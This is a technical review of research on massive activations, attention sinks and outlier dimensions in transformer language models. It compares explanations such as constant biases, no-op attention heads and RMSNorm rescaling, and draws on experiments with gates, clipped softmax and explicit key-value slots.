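SwiGLU is an efficient way to make massive activations, but models also form them without it. Sun, Canziani and colleagues trained 7-billion-parameter models with different feed-forward designs. An older design without SwiGLU's multiplication reached a peak activation of 3,369, compared with 3,818 for SwiGLU, at the same perplexity. The design with a single linear layer reached 688, and a model made only of attention blocks reached 637. The last two built up their peaks gradually over several layers.

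Once written, the huge values persist because the middle blocks typically add values 100 to 1,000 times smaller in the affected dimensions. One or a few late blocks then cancel the huge values by adding values of about the same size with the opposite sign. This makes the token's ordinary entries, which were still in the stream, readable again. Without this cancellation, the final normalization would reduce almost every first token to the same few numbers, and the model could hardly use the first word to predict the second.

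### Why almost any first token works

Sun, Canziani and colleagues placed every token in each model's vocabulary at the start of a text and checked whether it developed massive activations. In LLaMA2-7B, 31,887 of 32,000 tokens did. The share was above 98 percent in all seven models tested and reached 99.93 percent in the two Qwen3 models. The same tokens rarely did so at later positions.

The reason is that the first token can attend only to itself. Softmax over a single token gives it a weight of exactly one, whatever the query and key are. Every head then returns the token's own value vector, and the whole attention block reduces to one fixed matrix:

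$$F_{\mathrm{attn}}(x_1) = W_{VO}\,x_1,$$

where $W_{VO}$ combines the value and output matrices of all the heads. At later positions, the output depends on the other words and on how much attention each receives. At the first position, the same matrix applies in every text, so training can shape it to turn the token toward $s$. By block 4, the token is close enough to $s$ to trigger the amplifier.

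The exceptions are mostly rare characters from scripts with little training text. Training barely changed their initial vectors from random starting values. This suggests that the matrix acts on something that training gives to nearly every other token, though Sun, Canziani and colleagues did not isolate it.

Periods and line breaks reach the same state in a different way. Their initial vectors align closely with the learned gains in RMSNorm, so they are unusually large after normalization. In the early layers, many heads then attend mainly from each of these tokens to itself. The token is therefore processed nearly like a first token, and the same fixed matrices turn it toward $s$.

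In LLaMA2-7B, only the attention blocks of the first two layers can read the first word before the amplifier acts. Of the other 30 attention blocks, 29 receive an almost constant vector, and the last one runs after the cancellation. This is consistent with the conjecture that the model copies the word's meaning elsewhere before the amplifier acts, but it does not prove that any copying takes place.

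### How the values become a constant in attention

After RMSNorm, the first token of LLaMA2-7B is little more than the two numbers calculated earlier, about 55 in dimension 1415 and −32 in dimension 2533. If $w_{1415}$ and $w_{2533}$ are the rows for these dimensions in the matrix that turns a head's input into its value vector, with the RMSNorm gains included, the first token's value vector is approximately

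$$v_1 \approx 55\,w_{1415} - 32\,w_{2533}.$$

Everything on the right is fixed after training. The key has the same form but uses rows from the key matrix. Each head in each layer has its own rows, so two numbers in the residual stream give every head its own constant key and value. Sun, Canziani and colleagues therefore call massive activations implicit parameters.

To see what these constants do, Sun, Chen and colleagues split a head's output at token $t$ into two parts. Let $C$ be the set of tokens with massive activations. Then

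$$o_t = \sum_{j \in C} a_{tj} v_j + \sum_{j \notin C} a_{tj} v_j.$$

They plotted both parts for the text "Summer is warm. Winter is cold.", where $C$ contains "Summer" and the first period. The first sum was nearly identical at every later token. Within each of layers 3, 15 and 30, it was also very similar across four other short texts. The head therefore adds about the same vector each time, as a bias would.

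But the word "bias" leaves out part of what happens. Call the total attention on $C$ at token $t$ $s_t$, and suppose all the tokens in $C$ have the same value vector $v_C$. The output becomes

$$o_t \approx s_t\,v_C + (1 - s_t)\,u_t,$$

where $u_t$ is what the head would have returned if the tokens in $C$ had not been there. The constant comes with a reduction in everything else. If $s_t$ is 0.9, the head adds nine tenths of $v_C$ and passes on only a tenth of what it read from the rest of the text. An ordinary bias would add a vector and leave $u_t$ alone. Moreover, $s_t$ depends on the query, so a head can change the mix from token to token. When $v_C$ is close to zero, the constant disappears and only the reduction remains, which is the no-op case of the next section.

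### Training GPT-2 with explicit biases

If massive activations exist to provide a constant key and value, a model that already has them should not need to form any. Sun, Chen and colleagues tested this by giving each head a learned key $k'$ and a learned value $v'$, which take part in attention as if they belonged to an extra token:

$$\mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{Q\,[K^{\top}\; k']}{\sqrt{d_{\mathrm{head}}}}\right)\begin{bmatrix} V \\ v'^{\top} \end{bmatrix}.$$

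They trained small GPT-2 models for 50,000 steps on about 2 billion tokens. One was standard, one had the extra keys and values, and one had a learned token in front of every text. They also tried three other ways of supplying a bias.

| Change to GPT-2 | Massive activations formed? | Validation loss |
|---|---|---|
| None | Yes | 3.04 |
| Learned token in front of every text | Yes | 3.04 |
| Learned key and value in each head | No | 3.04 |
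| Extra key and value, both fixed at zero | Yes | Not reported |
| Learned position-based term in the attention scores | Yes | Not reported |
| Learned constant added to each head's output | Yes | Not reported |

The 3.04 that the paper reports as perplexity is almost certainly the loss, which would put the perplexity at about 21. With learned keys and values, the largest activations grew gradually with depth instead of jumping. Most of the attention went to the extra slot, even in the first layer, where a standard GPT-2 would not yet have any massive activations.

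Adding a constant to the output supplies $v_C$ but does not reduce $u_t$. A zero key and value can reduce $u_t$ but supply no constant. The position-based term can draw attention to the first token but does not make that token's value vector constant. Only the learned key and value both reduce $u_t$ and supply a constant, and they were the only change that removed the massive activations.

This does not show whether the models needed the constant itself or only an adjustable place to put attention. A learned key with its value fixed at zero would have tested that. OpenAI's GPT-OSS comes close to this design, since each head has a learned score for attending to nothing, with no value attached. It still forms massive activations. In *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs*, Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues (2025) suspect that this is because the model has nowhere else to put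 a bias, but they did not test this by adding the missing value.

The positive result has also been hard to extend. Owen and colleagues repeated the experiment with a GPT-2 trained on 50 billion tokens, and the extra keys and values again shrank the massive activations. But throughout training, the model scored lower than the standard one on HellaSwag, a test of choosing sensible sentence endings. Models with the same validation loss can evidently differ in this way.

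In a 1-billion-parameter LLaMA model trained on 100 billion tokens, the method failed to shrink the largest activation, which was 1,512 with the extra keys and values and 1,416 without them. Average accuracy on other tasks was 49.6 percent with them and 50.3 percent without. The modified model no longer meets the thousandfold definition, but only because its median activation rose from 0.8 to 3.1. The model had an explicit bias available in every layer but mostly did not use it. Attention went to the extra slot from layer 3 to layer 6 and then returned to the start marker.

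Nobody has explained why the two architectures behave differently. The GPT-2 result shows that a network can work without massive activations when it has another source of constant keys and values, but in LLaMA they formed even with such a source.

### Does the constant have to be huge?

One objection to the bias account is that a network can store constants in ordinary parameters. LLaMA2 has no bias vectors in its linear layers, but massive activations also form in OpenAI's GPT-2, which has bias vectors throughout, and in Qwen2.5, which has them in the layers that compute queries, keys and values.

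Ordinary biases can't do quite the same job, however. In GPT-2, a bias vector added to every key shifts all the scores for a given query by the same amount, and softmax cancels the shift. A bias added to every value adds a constant to the output, since the attention weights sum to one. This is the same as the last variant in the table, which failed. The network therefore has other places for constants, but standard attention lacks a constant that competes with the real tokens for attention.

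Even this doesn't explain why the activations are so large. If every text begins with the same start marker, the marker's vector at each layer is the same in every text, because the marker attends only to itself. The model therefore gets a constant key and value without needing massive activations. Yet GPT-2 formed them even when a learned token was placed in front of every text. Because the marker's vector is constant, replacing its massive activations with their average changes nothing, so that test provides little evidence about models with a fixed start marker.

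If the size contributes anything, it must therefore be something other than constancy. Sun, Canziani and colleagues argue that it makes the first token easy to distinguish from other tokens. Because only a few entries remain large after normalization, the token's keys lie in a space of one or two dimensions, well away from ordinary keys. A head can then learn queries that consistently match the first token best. In support, they found that heads with more room to separate keys used the first token more. When they raised the length of the key vectors from 8 to 128, the share of heads with an attention sink rose from 4.1 to 46 percent, and the peak activation rose from 291 to 3,818.

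A model can also make the first token stand out in other ways. The same researchers replaced RMSNorm with DynamicTanh, which squashes each entry separately, so it cannot turn one huge value into a vector of near-zeros. The peak activation fell to 153, but 61 percent of heads had a sink, and perplexity was 10.0, compared with 10.1 for the standard model. The first token still served as a stable reference point. Owen and colleagues made the same replacement in their LLaMA model. The peak fell from 1,416 to 47, and attention remained concentrated, though less strongly. Average accuracy fell from 50.3 to 49.9 percent.

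The choice of optimizer, the procedure that turns gradients into weight changes, also seems to matter. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026) describes a 1.4-billion-parameter model that did not develop the usual outliers. Park and colleagues trained it on a trillion tokens with an optimizer they chose to prevent outliers. Changing the optimizer does not give attention a new place to store constants, so it should not have helped if the lack of such a place were enough to force massive activations.

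The bias account might extend beyond attention. A unit in a feed-forward block needs a threshold, which a bias would normally set. *Transformer MLP Gate Thresholds Are Couplings to a Carried Reference Direction* (2026) argues that the threshold comes from a reference direction carried in the residual stream. In some SwiGLU models, the largest coordinates of that direction are the dimensions where massive activations occur.

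That overlap is weaker evidence than it looks. Feed-forward blocks process each token separately, so a huge value at the first token cannot directly set a threshold at the fiftieth. The overlap could also come from averaging. In a text of 1,000 tokens, one value of 2,557 adds about 2.6 to the average for its dimension, more than ten times the median activation in LLaMA2-7B. If the reference direction is an average that includes the first token, it will point toward the massive-activation dimensions whether or not those dimensions matter for other tokens.

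### Compression in the middle layers

Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues give massive activations a larger role. They start from a known pattern, the compression valley, in which a model's internal vectors seem to occupy far fewer directions in the middle layers than at either end. To measure it, they stack the vectors of all $T$ tokens into a matrix $X$ and compute its singular values $\sigma_1 \ge \sigma_2 \ge \dots$, whose squares give the amount of the matrix's total size along each of a set of perpendicular directions. The entropy is

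$$H(X) = -\sum_j p_j \log p_j, \qquad p_j = \frac{\sigma_j^2}{\sum_i \sigma_i^2}.$$

It is zero if everything lies along one direction and high if many directions share the total equally.

The researchers prove that a massive activation forces this entropy down. Let $M$ be the squared length of the first token's vector and $R$ the sum of the squared lengths of the others. Let $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, measure how closely the others line up with the first. Then

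$$\sigma_1^2 \ge M + \alpha R, \qquad\text{so}\qquad p_1 \ge \frac{M + \alpha R}{M + R}.$$

In LLaMA2-7B, $M$ is about 8.8 million. Suppose the text has 1,000 tokens and, as before, all ordinary entries have the median magnitude of 0.2. Then $R$ is about 164,000, and a single direction holds at least 98 percent of the total even if $\alpha$ is zero.

The predicted pattern appears in six real models with 410 million to 8 billion parameters. In these models, the entropy dropped at the layers where the first token's vector became very long. Changes in that length from one layer to the next had an average correlation of −0.9 with changes in entropy and 0.58 with changes in the share of heads with a sink. In two Pythia models, all three effects appeared together after about 1,000 training steps.

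Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues also removed what the first feed-forward block adds to the start token in LLaMA3-8B, which stopped the massive activations from forming. The entropy stayed between 0.4 and 0.5 instead of falling to 0.02, and the share of heads with a sink fell from at least 85 percent to zero. But in Pythia-410M and Qwen2-7B, the massive activations form in several stages, and the compression disappeared only when they removed all the stages. In some cases, the sinks remained after the compression disappeared.

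They propose that massive activations divide a model's work into three phases. Early layers mix information between tokens, middle layers compress it and largely stop the mixing, and the last layers refine each token for prediction. As evidence that compression is useful, they report that simple classifiers trained on each layer's vectors worked best at 25 to 75 percent of the model's depth. On 32 tasks that use the vectors to compare or sort texts, the middle layers beat early and late ones by 10 to 20 percent. Next-word prediction, by contrast, kept improving up to the final layers.

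The proof and the interventions establish that massive activations cause the drop in entropy. The inference from this to a useful function is much weaker, because the entropy measure includes the first token. Making one vector in any set a thousand times longer collapses the set's entropy but leaves the other vectors, and the information in them, unchanged. The theorem therefore does not show that the model compresses information about the rest of the text. A better test would exclude the first token from the matrix and check whether the drop in entropy remains.

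The good performance of the middle layers may have another cause. The last layers specialize in predicting the next word, which could make their vectors worse for other purposes regardless of any outliers. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues measured entropy and attention after removing the massive activations, but did not report whether the middle layers then became worse at the classification tasks.

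More detailed measurements also place the best representations after the point of lowest entropy. *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models* (2026) examined whether a model's vectors reflect what a text means or merely which words it contains. Shared wording influenced the vectors most near the point of lowest entropy and just after it, and the vectors captured meaning poorly there. They separated texts cleanly by meaning only in later layers, after entropy had begun to rise.

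## Do outliers let attention heads do nothing?

The bias account holds that massive activations exist to supply a constant. Many researchers think the constant is incidental and that massive activations matter because they draw attention away from other tokens. An attention head usually does something fairly specific, such as copying an earlier word, which isn't useful at most tokens. With softmax, the head cannot attend to nothing, but it can perform a no-op by putting nearly all of its weight on a token with a tiny value vector.

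Suppose a head can attend to four tokens. The first has the value vector (0.01, −0.02), and the others have (3, 1), (−1, 2) and (2, −2). If all four scores are 0, each token gets a weight of 0.25 and the output is about (1.00, 0.25). Raising the first token's score to 8 gives it a weight of 0.999 and leaves about 0.0003 for each of the others. The output shrinks to (0.011, −0.020), about 2 percent of its former length.

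The head can do almost nothing only if the first token has both a high score and a tiny value vector. With a score of 2, the output would keep about 39 percent of its length. If the first token's value were (3, 1), the head would add roughly (3, 1) every time, which would act as a bias. Longer texts require higher scores. With 999 other tokens at a score of 0, the first token needs a score of 13.8 to get a weight of 0.999. No finite score makes the other tokens' weights exactly zero.

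A head can do nothing by putting most of its attention on the first token and giving that token a value near zero. Large activations can help with both, because they make the first token's key and value nearly constant in every head. Gu and colleagues found that the first token's key and value vectors are much shorter than those of other tokens, so its high attention scores come from its key pointing in nearly the same direction as most queries. In LLaMA2-7B, the first token's value vector depends almost entirely on two rows of the value matrix, so a head can make it tiny by learning rows that are small or that nearly cancel. Without the large activations, the head would need a value matrix that maps every possible first word close to zero but still produces normal values for words later in the text.

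This explains why the first token should stand out, but not obviously why its activations reach the thousands. If one entry is 100 and the other 4,095 are 0.2, RMSNorm already scales the large entry to 63.5, just under the ceiling of 64. But the ordinary entries together would still have about 13 percent of the normalized vector's length, compared with 0.4 percent at the sizes LLaMA2-7B reaches. Perhaps the extra size removes what is left of the first word from the value vector. That would be unnecessary in a model with a fixed start marker, because the marker's value vector is already constant.

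### Building in an off switch

Bondarenko, Nagel and Blankevoort (2023), in *Quantizable Transformers*, developed the no-op argument by studying BERT. They recorded outliers at the outputs of two late feed-forward blocks and found more than 97 percent of them at periods, commas and the marker that separates sentences. A head that they associated with the dimension containing the most outliers gave almost all of its attention to the same kinds of token, which had small value vectors. The choice of head is questionable, because every head reads all the dimensions, but they saw similar patterns in several heads. In an image model, the outliers were mostly at uninformative patches such as background, and a head in the next layer attended to those patches.

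They argue that outliers arise because an attention head needs a wide gap between its scores to give most tokens a weight near zero. Normalization limits how far apart the inputs to attention can be, so an earlier feed-forward block has to output a very large value to produce that gap after normalization. Because softmax never produces an exact zero, training keeps widening the gap, so the outliers should keep growing.

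If that is right, a model with an easier way to do nothing should not need outliers. Bondarenko and colleagues tried two. Clipped softmax stretches each attention weight $p$ slightly and cuts off whatever falls outside the range from 0 to 1:

$$\mathrm{clip}\big((\zeta-\gamma)\,p + \gamma,\; 0,\; 1\big), \qquad \zeta \ge 1,\ \gamma \le 0.$$

With $\zeta = 1$ and $\gamma = -0.03$, any weight below about 0.029 becomes exactly zero. Setting $\zeta$ above 1, which allows weights of exactly one, did little to reduce the outliers.

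The other method, gated attention, keeps softmax unchanged and multiplies each head's output at token $t$ by a gate, $\mathrm{sigmoid}(G(x_t))$. Here $G$ is a small learned layer applied to the token's current vector, $x_t$, and the sigmoid function maps its output to a number between 0 and 1. In BERT, the gates add less than 0.009 percent to the model's size per attention layer.

| Model | Attention | Perplexity | Largest activation | Kurtosis | Perplexity in 8 bits |
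|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | Standard | 4.49 | 735 | 3,076 | 1,294 |
| BERT-base | Clipped | 4.39 | 21.5 | 80 | 4.52 |
| BERT-base | Gated | 4.45 | 39.2 | 201 | 4.65 |
| OPT-125M | Standard | 15.84 | 340 | 1,778 | 21.18 |
| OPT-125M | Clipped | 16.29 | 63.2 | 19,728 | 37.20 |
| OPT-125M | Gated | 15.55 | 8.7 | 18.9 | 16.02 |
| OPT-350M | Standard | 13.19 | 253 | 2,689 | 37.52 |
| OPT-350M | Gated | 13.01 | 65.4 | 261 | 14.42 |
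| OPT-1.3B | Standard | 12.13 | 428 | 2,756 | 989.6 |
| OPT-1.3B | Gated | 12.21 | 67.2 | 444 | 29.95 |

The gate shrank the outliers in all four models. It lowered perplexity by 1 to 2 percent in the smaller models and raised it by 0.7 percent in the largest, so any advantage the gate has over outliers is slight and may disappear in larger models. Clipped softmax worked in BERT but not in OPT, a family of models that predict text from left to right. In OPT-125M, it reduced the largest activation while kurtosis rose elevenfold, so the outliers became smaller but even more isolated.

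When Bondarenko and colleagues initialized the gates almost fully open, the models still formed strong outliers and performed like standard ones. A network may keep using whichever way of turning off a head it learns first. Something similar could explain why Owen and colleagues' LLaMA model mostly ignored the explicit keys and values it was given.

### The cost that perplexity missed

In *Is It a Free Lunch for Removing Outliers during Pretraining?*, Liao and Monz (2024) pretrained BERT with standard and clipped softmax, then fine-tuned both models on GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tasks, without any quantization. The clipped model had slightly better pretraining perplexity, at 4.51 against 4.71, but it did worse on every GLUE task and averaged 68.1 against the standard model's 81.7.

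Liao and Monz attribute the gap to text length. If clipping sets no weight to zero, a head's weights over $T$ tokens sum to

$$\zeta + (T-1)\gamma$$

instead of one, so the total depends on $T$. Their BERT-base used $\zeta = 1$ and $\gamma = -0.025$. A head that spreads its attention evenly over 10 tokens would then have a total weight of 0.775, and over 32 tokens it would have 0.225. Over 128 tokens, every weight would fall below the cutoff and the head would output nothing. All the pretraining texts were 128 tokens long, but fine-tuning texts vary in length, so the same head can have a much stronger effect than it had in training. In line with this, the clipped model got steadily worse than the standard one at filling in missing words as the texts became shorter.

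Left-to-right models always have the same problem, because the first token can attend only to itself while the last can attend to the whole text. A fixed cutoff therefore clips much more near the end of the text. Liao and Monz think this is why clipping failed in OPT.

They proposed recalculating $\gamma$ for each length so that the total stays fixed. This raised the GLUE average to 73.8, still about 8 points below the standard model. In OPT-125M, perplexity fell from 16.29 to 15.86, close to the standard model's 15.84, but most of the outliers came back. The largest activation was 241, compared with 63 under ordinary clipping and 340 in the standard model. In OPT-350M, the method gave much worse 8-bit results than standard attention.

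The GLUE result does not show that losing outliers hurts a model, because clipping also deletes small attention weights that may carry information. Those weights then stop learning, since a clipped weight passes back no gradient. A gate avoids both problems, and its softmax weights sum to one at any sequence length, but Liao and Monz did not test one. Their result is better evidence that pretraining loss alone is not enough to judge a model. A model can match or beat another on perplexity and still score 13 points lower after fine-tuning, a much larger gap than the one Owen and colleagues found on HellaSwag.

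### Heads that switch on and off

If the no-op argument holds, heads should attend to the first token when they have nothing to add and to other tokens when they do. Guo, Pai and colleagues (2024), in *Active-Dormant Attention Heads*, found a head in layer 16 of Llama 2-7B that fits this description. It attends to a variety of tokens on GitHub code, where they call it active, and almost entirely to the first token on Wikipedia articles, where they call it dormant.

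A toy task built from the letter patterns of Shakespeare gives a closer look at how a head switches between working and idling. Usually the next character depends only on the current one, but after a "t", an "e" or a space, it is a copy of the character before that trigger. In a one-layer model trained on this task, the feed-forward block learned to make the ordinary predictions, and the single attention head learned to do the copying. When the current character was not a trigger, the head attended to the start token, which had the shortest value vector in the text. Deleting the head's output made the copying worse than random guessing but had no effect on the ordinary predictions, which is good evidence that the head was idle while it attended to the start token.

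The one-layer model did this without any massive activations. Those appeared only in models with at least three layers, and only with softmax attention and Adam, the usual optimizer for language models. Training the three-layer model with plain gradient descent removed them. A trained deeper model, however, depended on a massive activation to do the same thing. When Guo and colleagues deleted the output of its first layer, the massive activation, the attention sink and the tiny value vector all disappeared.

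Guo and colleagues also explain how a sink and its tiny value vector could develop together. If the start token's value is small, moving attention onto it is a cheap way to silence the head, so its score rises. If the token is already getting most of the attention, its value is added almost everywhere, so training shrinks it. In a simplified version of the toy model with the value held constant, they prove that the score grows with training time $t$ as

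$$\alpha(t) = \tfrac{1}{2}\log t + \text{a bounded term}.$$

Going from 1,000 to 10,000 steps would add only about 1.15 to the score. Growth slows because the gradient shrinks as the other tokens' weights approach zero.

The evidence that outliers keep growing during training is mixed. In OLMo-7B, Guo and colleagues found that the start token's vector lengthened roughly linearly during training while its value vector shrank, although their test for logarithmic growth in the attention scores was inconclusive. But when Sun, Canziani and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 200 billion tokens instead of 100 billion, the share of heads with a sink rose from 46.0 to 63.3 percent while the outlier's peak activation fell from 3,818 to 1,848.

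Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, describe another switching head, in Gemma 7B, that responds to apostrophes and otherwise attends to the start marker. They argue more broadly that heads need to switch off to prevent over-mixing, in which the tokens' vectors become too similar. Each attention block adds to every token a weighted average of what it reads from other tokens, and repeating this over dozens of layers can cause over-mixing. Attention to a nearly empty token adds almost nothing to the average. They support this with theory and with experiments on how context length, depth and the packing of texts in training affect sinks.

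If over-mixing is the problem, a no-op helps the whole stack of layers, including layers where the head could have attended to a mildly relevant token. The two explanations are hard to distinguish from attention patterns because both predict that heads will concentrate their attention on the first token.

*Towards Understanding Massive Activations in Attention Sink Mechanism* (2026) builds on the mixing idea by attributing different functions to sinks and massive activations. Sinks limit mixing among ordinary tokens, while massive activations limit mixing between the sink and all other tokens, which keeps the sink's content from leaking into the text. In one experiment with massive activations entirely suppressed, setting the sink token's value vector to zero was enough to bring the sinks back. This fits the arithmetic above, in which the large entries make a tiny value vector easy to produce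 and so become unnecessary once that vector is set to zero by hand.

### A proof that softmax needs a sink

Observations like these can't rule out that a different training run would have found a solution with no sink. *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (Ran-Milo, 2026) proves that one simple task has no such solution.

Each input is a start token followed by vectors with random content, and one of these vectors, at a random position $j$, carries a trigger mark. The model should output the average of the tokens so far at the trigger and nothing anywhere else:

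$$y^{(j)} = \frac{1}{j-1}\sum_{k=2}^{j} x^{(k)}, \qquad y^{(i)} = 0 \ \text{ for } i \neq j.$$

This is a simplified version of the apostrophe head and the code head. Error here means the largest error at any position in any possible input.

Under the first theorem, a model with a single layer of softmax attention must have an almost total sink if it does the task almost perfectly. Specifically, for any small $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$, there is an error level $\eta$ such that every model with an error of at most $\eta$ gives the start token a weight of at least $1-\varepsilon$ at all non-trigger positions, with probability at least $1-\delta$.

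The proof starts with the start token, which attends only to itself, so its output is its own value vector. The correct output there is zero, so that vector must be close to zero. Suppose that at some non-trigger position the head gives noticeable weight to an ordinary token. The output there must still be zero, so that token's value must also be close to zero. Other tokens can't be counted on to cancel it, because the model also has to be right on very short texts, where there are no others, and adding tokens to a text can only lower the weight on each existing one.

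Because the content is random, this would have to be true for a whole range of tokens, including pairs that differ in just one coordinate. Ran-Milo places each member of such a pair directly before a trigger. The two correct averages differ by half the difference between the tokens. But the head multiplies every token by the same value matrix, which maps both members of the pair to almost zero, so its outputs can differ only along the direction of the trigger's value vector. The outputs therefore can't match both averages, and the supposed model without a sink can't exist.

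A second theorem proves a weaker result for models with several layers, in which at least one layer must have a near-total sink at one or more non-trigger positions. The third concerns ReLU attention, which replaces negative scores with zero and does not make the weights sum to one. Ran-Milo constructs a one-layer ReLU model that does the task perfectly and never attends to the start token. Its query is zero except at the trigger, so all its attention weights are zero at every other position.

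As predicted, small trained softmax models put nearly all their attention on the start token at non-trigger positions, while ReLU models put almost none there. In a four-layer softmax model with four heads per layer, some heads had no sink, which the second theorem allows. Guo and colleagues had also found that ReLU attention removed the sink in their copying task.

In Guo and colleagues' simplified model, the loss can reach its minimum with a sink of any strength. This looks inconsistent with the first theorem, but they assumed that every text contains the same number of each character. What the head reads from the rest of the text is then always the same, so the start token's value vector can cancel it. This is impossible when the content is random, and real text is closer to random in this respect.

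The theorems are about attention sinks, not massive activations. The start token in Ran-Milo's task is a vector containing a single 1, so its norm is never larger than any other token's, and the models have no normalization layers. The sink forms without an outlier in the residual stream. The multi-layer theorem also applies only to stacks of attention layers without feed-forward blocks or residual connections, although Ran-Milo included residual connections in some experiments. Both theorems also require near-perfect accuracy on every input, which no language model achieves. A head in a real model can produce a small output when it should produce none without doing harm.

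Within those limits, this result is the strongest support for any necessity claim in this debate. Softmax attention needs a sink to report the content in some cases and output nothing in others. The result does not cover models with a gate that multiplies the output after softmax, and Ran-Milo notes that gated models don't have sinks.

### A constant or a multiplier?

The previous section didn't settle whether the model needs the constant that massive activations supply or only a place to put unwanted attention. Sun, Chen and colleagues gave each GPT-2 head a learned key and value that provided both, so the success of this change doesn't show which one the model needs.

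An, Zhao and colleagues (2025) separated them in *Systematic Outliers in Large Language Models* by training five versions of GPT-2 on about 2 billion tokens. In the table, $u_t$ is what a head would normally return at token $t$, $v'$ is a learned vector, $s_t$ is the weight that an extra learned key receives at token $t$, and $g_t$ is a learned multiplier that depends on the input.

| Version | Output of a head | Outliers formed? |
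|---|---|---|
| Standard | $u_t$ | Yes |
| Fixed bias | $u_t + v'$ | Yes |
| Input-dependent bias | $u_t + s_t v'$ | Yes |
| Learned key and value | $(1-s_t)\,u_t + s_t v'$ | No |
| Input-dependent multiplier | $g_t\,u_t$ | No |

The third and fourth versions differ only in whether $u_t$ shrinks as the bias grows, and only the fourth prevented outliers. The last version has no constant and also prevented them. In these models, then, the outliers gave the head a way to reduce its output. Measurements on LLaMA2-7B fit this interpretation: tokens with outliers have unusually small value vectors, so they contribute little as a constant, and the attention they receive varies between 20 and 95 percent across heads and tokens.

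The multiplier did not worsen perplexity, which was 26.95 on WikiText compared with 27.24 for standard GPT-2. It lowered the loss faster early in training, but the final validation losses were about equal. It also made the model far easier to compress. With weights stored in 8 bits, the model's perplexity was 29.22, compared with 93.44 for standard GPT-2. After An and colleagues set half the weights to zero, the perplexities were 39.47 and 7,236.

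These are small models, and results from GPT-2 don't always carry over to larger ones. Sun, Canziani and colleagues tested gates at a more realistic size, in their 7-billion-parameter models. They varied the gate's input and whether there was a separate gate for each channel (one entry of a head's output), one for each head, or one for the whole attention block.

| Gate | Perplexity | Heads with a sink | Peak activation |
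|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.1 | 46.0% | 3,818 |
| Reads the current state, per channel | 10.0 | 4.5% | 202 |
| Reads the current state, per head | 10.1 | 6.4% | 186 |
| Reads the current state, one per token | 10.2 | 31.2% | 316 |
| Fixed, per channel | 10.1 | 42.2% | 1,922 |
| Fixed, per head | 10.1 | 41.3% | 1,884 |
| Fixed, one for the block | 10.2 | 44.3% | 1,797 |
| Reads only the position | 10.1 | 41.1% | 1,755 |
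| Reads only the token's identity | 10.0 | 31.1% | 1,966 |

Gates computed from the current state nearly eliminated both sinks and massive activations, as long as each head had its own gate. Fixed gates left the sinks in place. They are a useful control because the network could already get the effect of a fixed multiplier by rescaling its existing output weights. Fixed gates still halved the peak activation, which is a reason not to read much into a change of that size.

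Information about the token's identity removed about a third of the sinks, and information about its position removed about a tenth. Whether a head should be active evidently depends partly on the token but mostly on the context, as expected for a head that is active on code and dormant on encyclopedia text.

The single gate per token can turn off the whole attention block but not individual heads, which is presumably why almost a third of the heads kept a sink. The peak activation, however, was only 316. Sun, Canziani and colleagues separated sinks from massive activations even more clearly by changing normalization instead. They normalized each block's output and, on the input side of attention, only the queries and keys. The peak fell to 92, but 42.0 percent of heads still had a sink, and perplexity was 10.0. A head can therefore do nothing by attending to a first token with ordinary-sized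 activations. If massive activations help heads do this, they are just one convenient way of marking the token.

It is harder to tell whether the no-op itself is useful, because all these models have some way to do it. The perplexity of the gated models shows only that sinks produce a no-op about as well as a purpose-built gate does. A gate might also help for other reasons, such as giving the model finer control over the size of a head's output.

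### When sinks fade and peaks grow

If massive activations exist mainly to create sinks, the two should rise and fall together. Sun, Canziani and colleagues found that they diverged sharply when the researchers changed which positions in the text counted toward the training loss. The baseline model learned to predict every token from position 1 to 4,096, while others learned to predict only tokens with a long stretch of text before them.

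| Positions that count toward the loss | Perplexity | Heads with a sink | Peak activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 256 | 12.4 | 42.1% | 5,411 |
| 1 to 1,024 | 10.6 | 46.3% | 4,442 |
| 1 to 4,096 | 10.1 | 46.0% | 3,818 |
| 1,024 to 4,096 | 10.1 | 13.0% | 38,470 |
| 1,024 to 5,120 | 10.1 | 8.0% | 42,365 |
| 2,048 to 4,096 | 10.6 | 1.2% | 7,193 |
| 2,048 to 6,144 | 10.0 | 5.8% | 30,634 |

The maximum context length made little difference to the sinks as long as training included short contexts. Without short contexts, most of the sinks disappeared. The researchers conclude that sinks mainly serve short-range prediction. Heads with a sink tend to attend to nearby tokens, and putting the rest of their attention on the first token lets them ignore distant text. These results fit poorly with the over-mixing account, since a longer text gives a head more tokens to mix.

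The way they measured sinks weakens this conclusion. For every model, they calculated the share of heads with a sink on texts of 64 tokens. A model trained only on positions from 1,024 onward was never trained to predict anything in the first 64 positions, so training did little to shape how its heads behave there. At position 3,000, those heads may still use the first token heavily. The drop from 46 to 13 percent could result as much from testing on such short texts as from a change in what the heads learned.

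In three of the four models trained only on long contexts, peak activations were eight to eleven times higher than in the baseline. If the sinks are gone, these models have enormous outliers that no longer let attention heads do nothing, and the no-op argument can't fully explain them. If the sinks remain but the measurements missed them, the argument could still hold, but it doesn't explain why the outliers grew, because RMSNorm removes almost all of the extra size. Measuring attention to the first token from positions beyond 1,024 would show whether the sinks are gone.

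## Do outliers set the scale of the other features?

The bias and no-op accounts explain little about outlier dimensions, because both depend on one token that stands apart from the rest and attracts attention, whereas an outlier dimension is large at nearly every token. The strongest case that outlier dimensions do useful work comes from Qiu and colleagues, who argue that these dimensions control the size of everything else in the vector.

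Qiu and colleagues base their argument on a similarity between softmax and RMSNorm. Both divide by a total, so one large entry makes the others smaller, an effect they call outlier-driven rescaling. For softmax, this is close to the no-op account, but the claim about RMSNorm is new.

*Root Mean Square Layer Normalization* presents it as an advantage that RMSNorm's output doesn't depend on the length of its input, because this stabilizes the activations. It also means that a block can't receive a smaller or larger version of the same vector. An outlier can get around this restriction, because a larger outlier raises the root mean square that every feature is divided by, which makes the other features smaller.

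### How one entry shrinks the others

Take a vector with 1,023 entries of 1 and one entry of 32. Its root-mean-square is

$$\sqrt{\frac{1023 + 32^2}{1024}} \approx 1.41,$$

so the ordinary entries come out of RMSNorm at about 0.71. If the outlier is 96, the root-mean-square rises to 3.16 and the ordinary entries come out at about 0.32. Tripling one number has more than halved the other 1,023. Sun, Chen and colleagues had already described the extreme form of this effect in massive activations.

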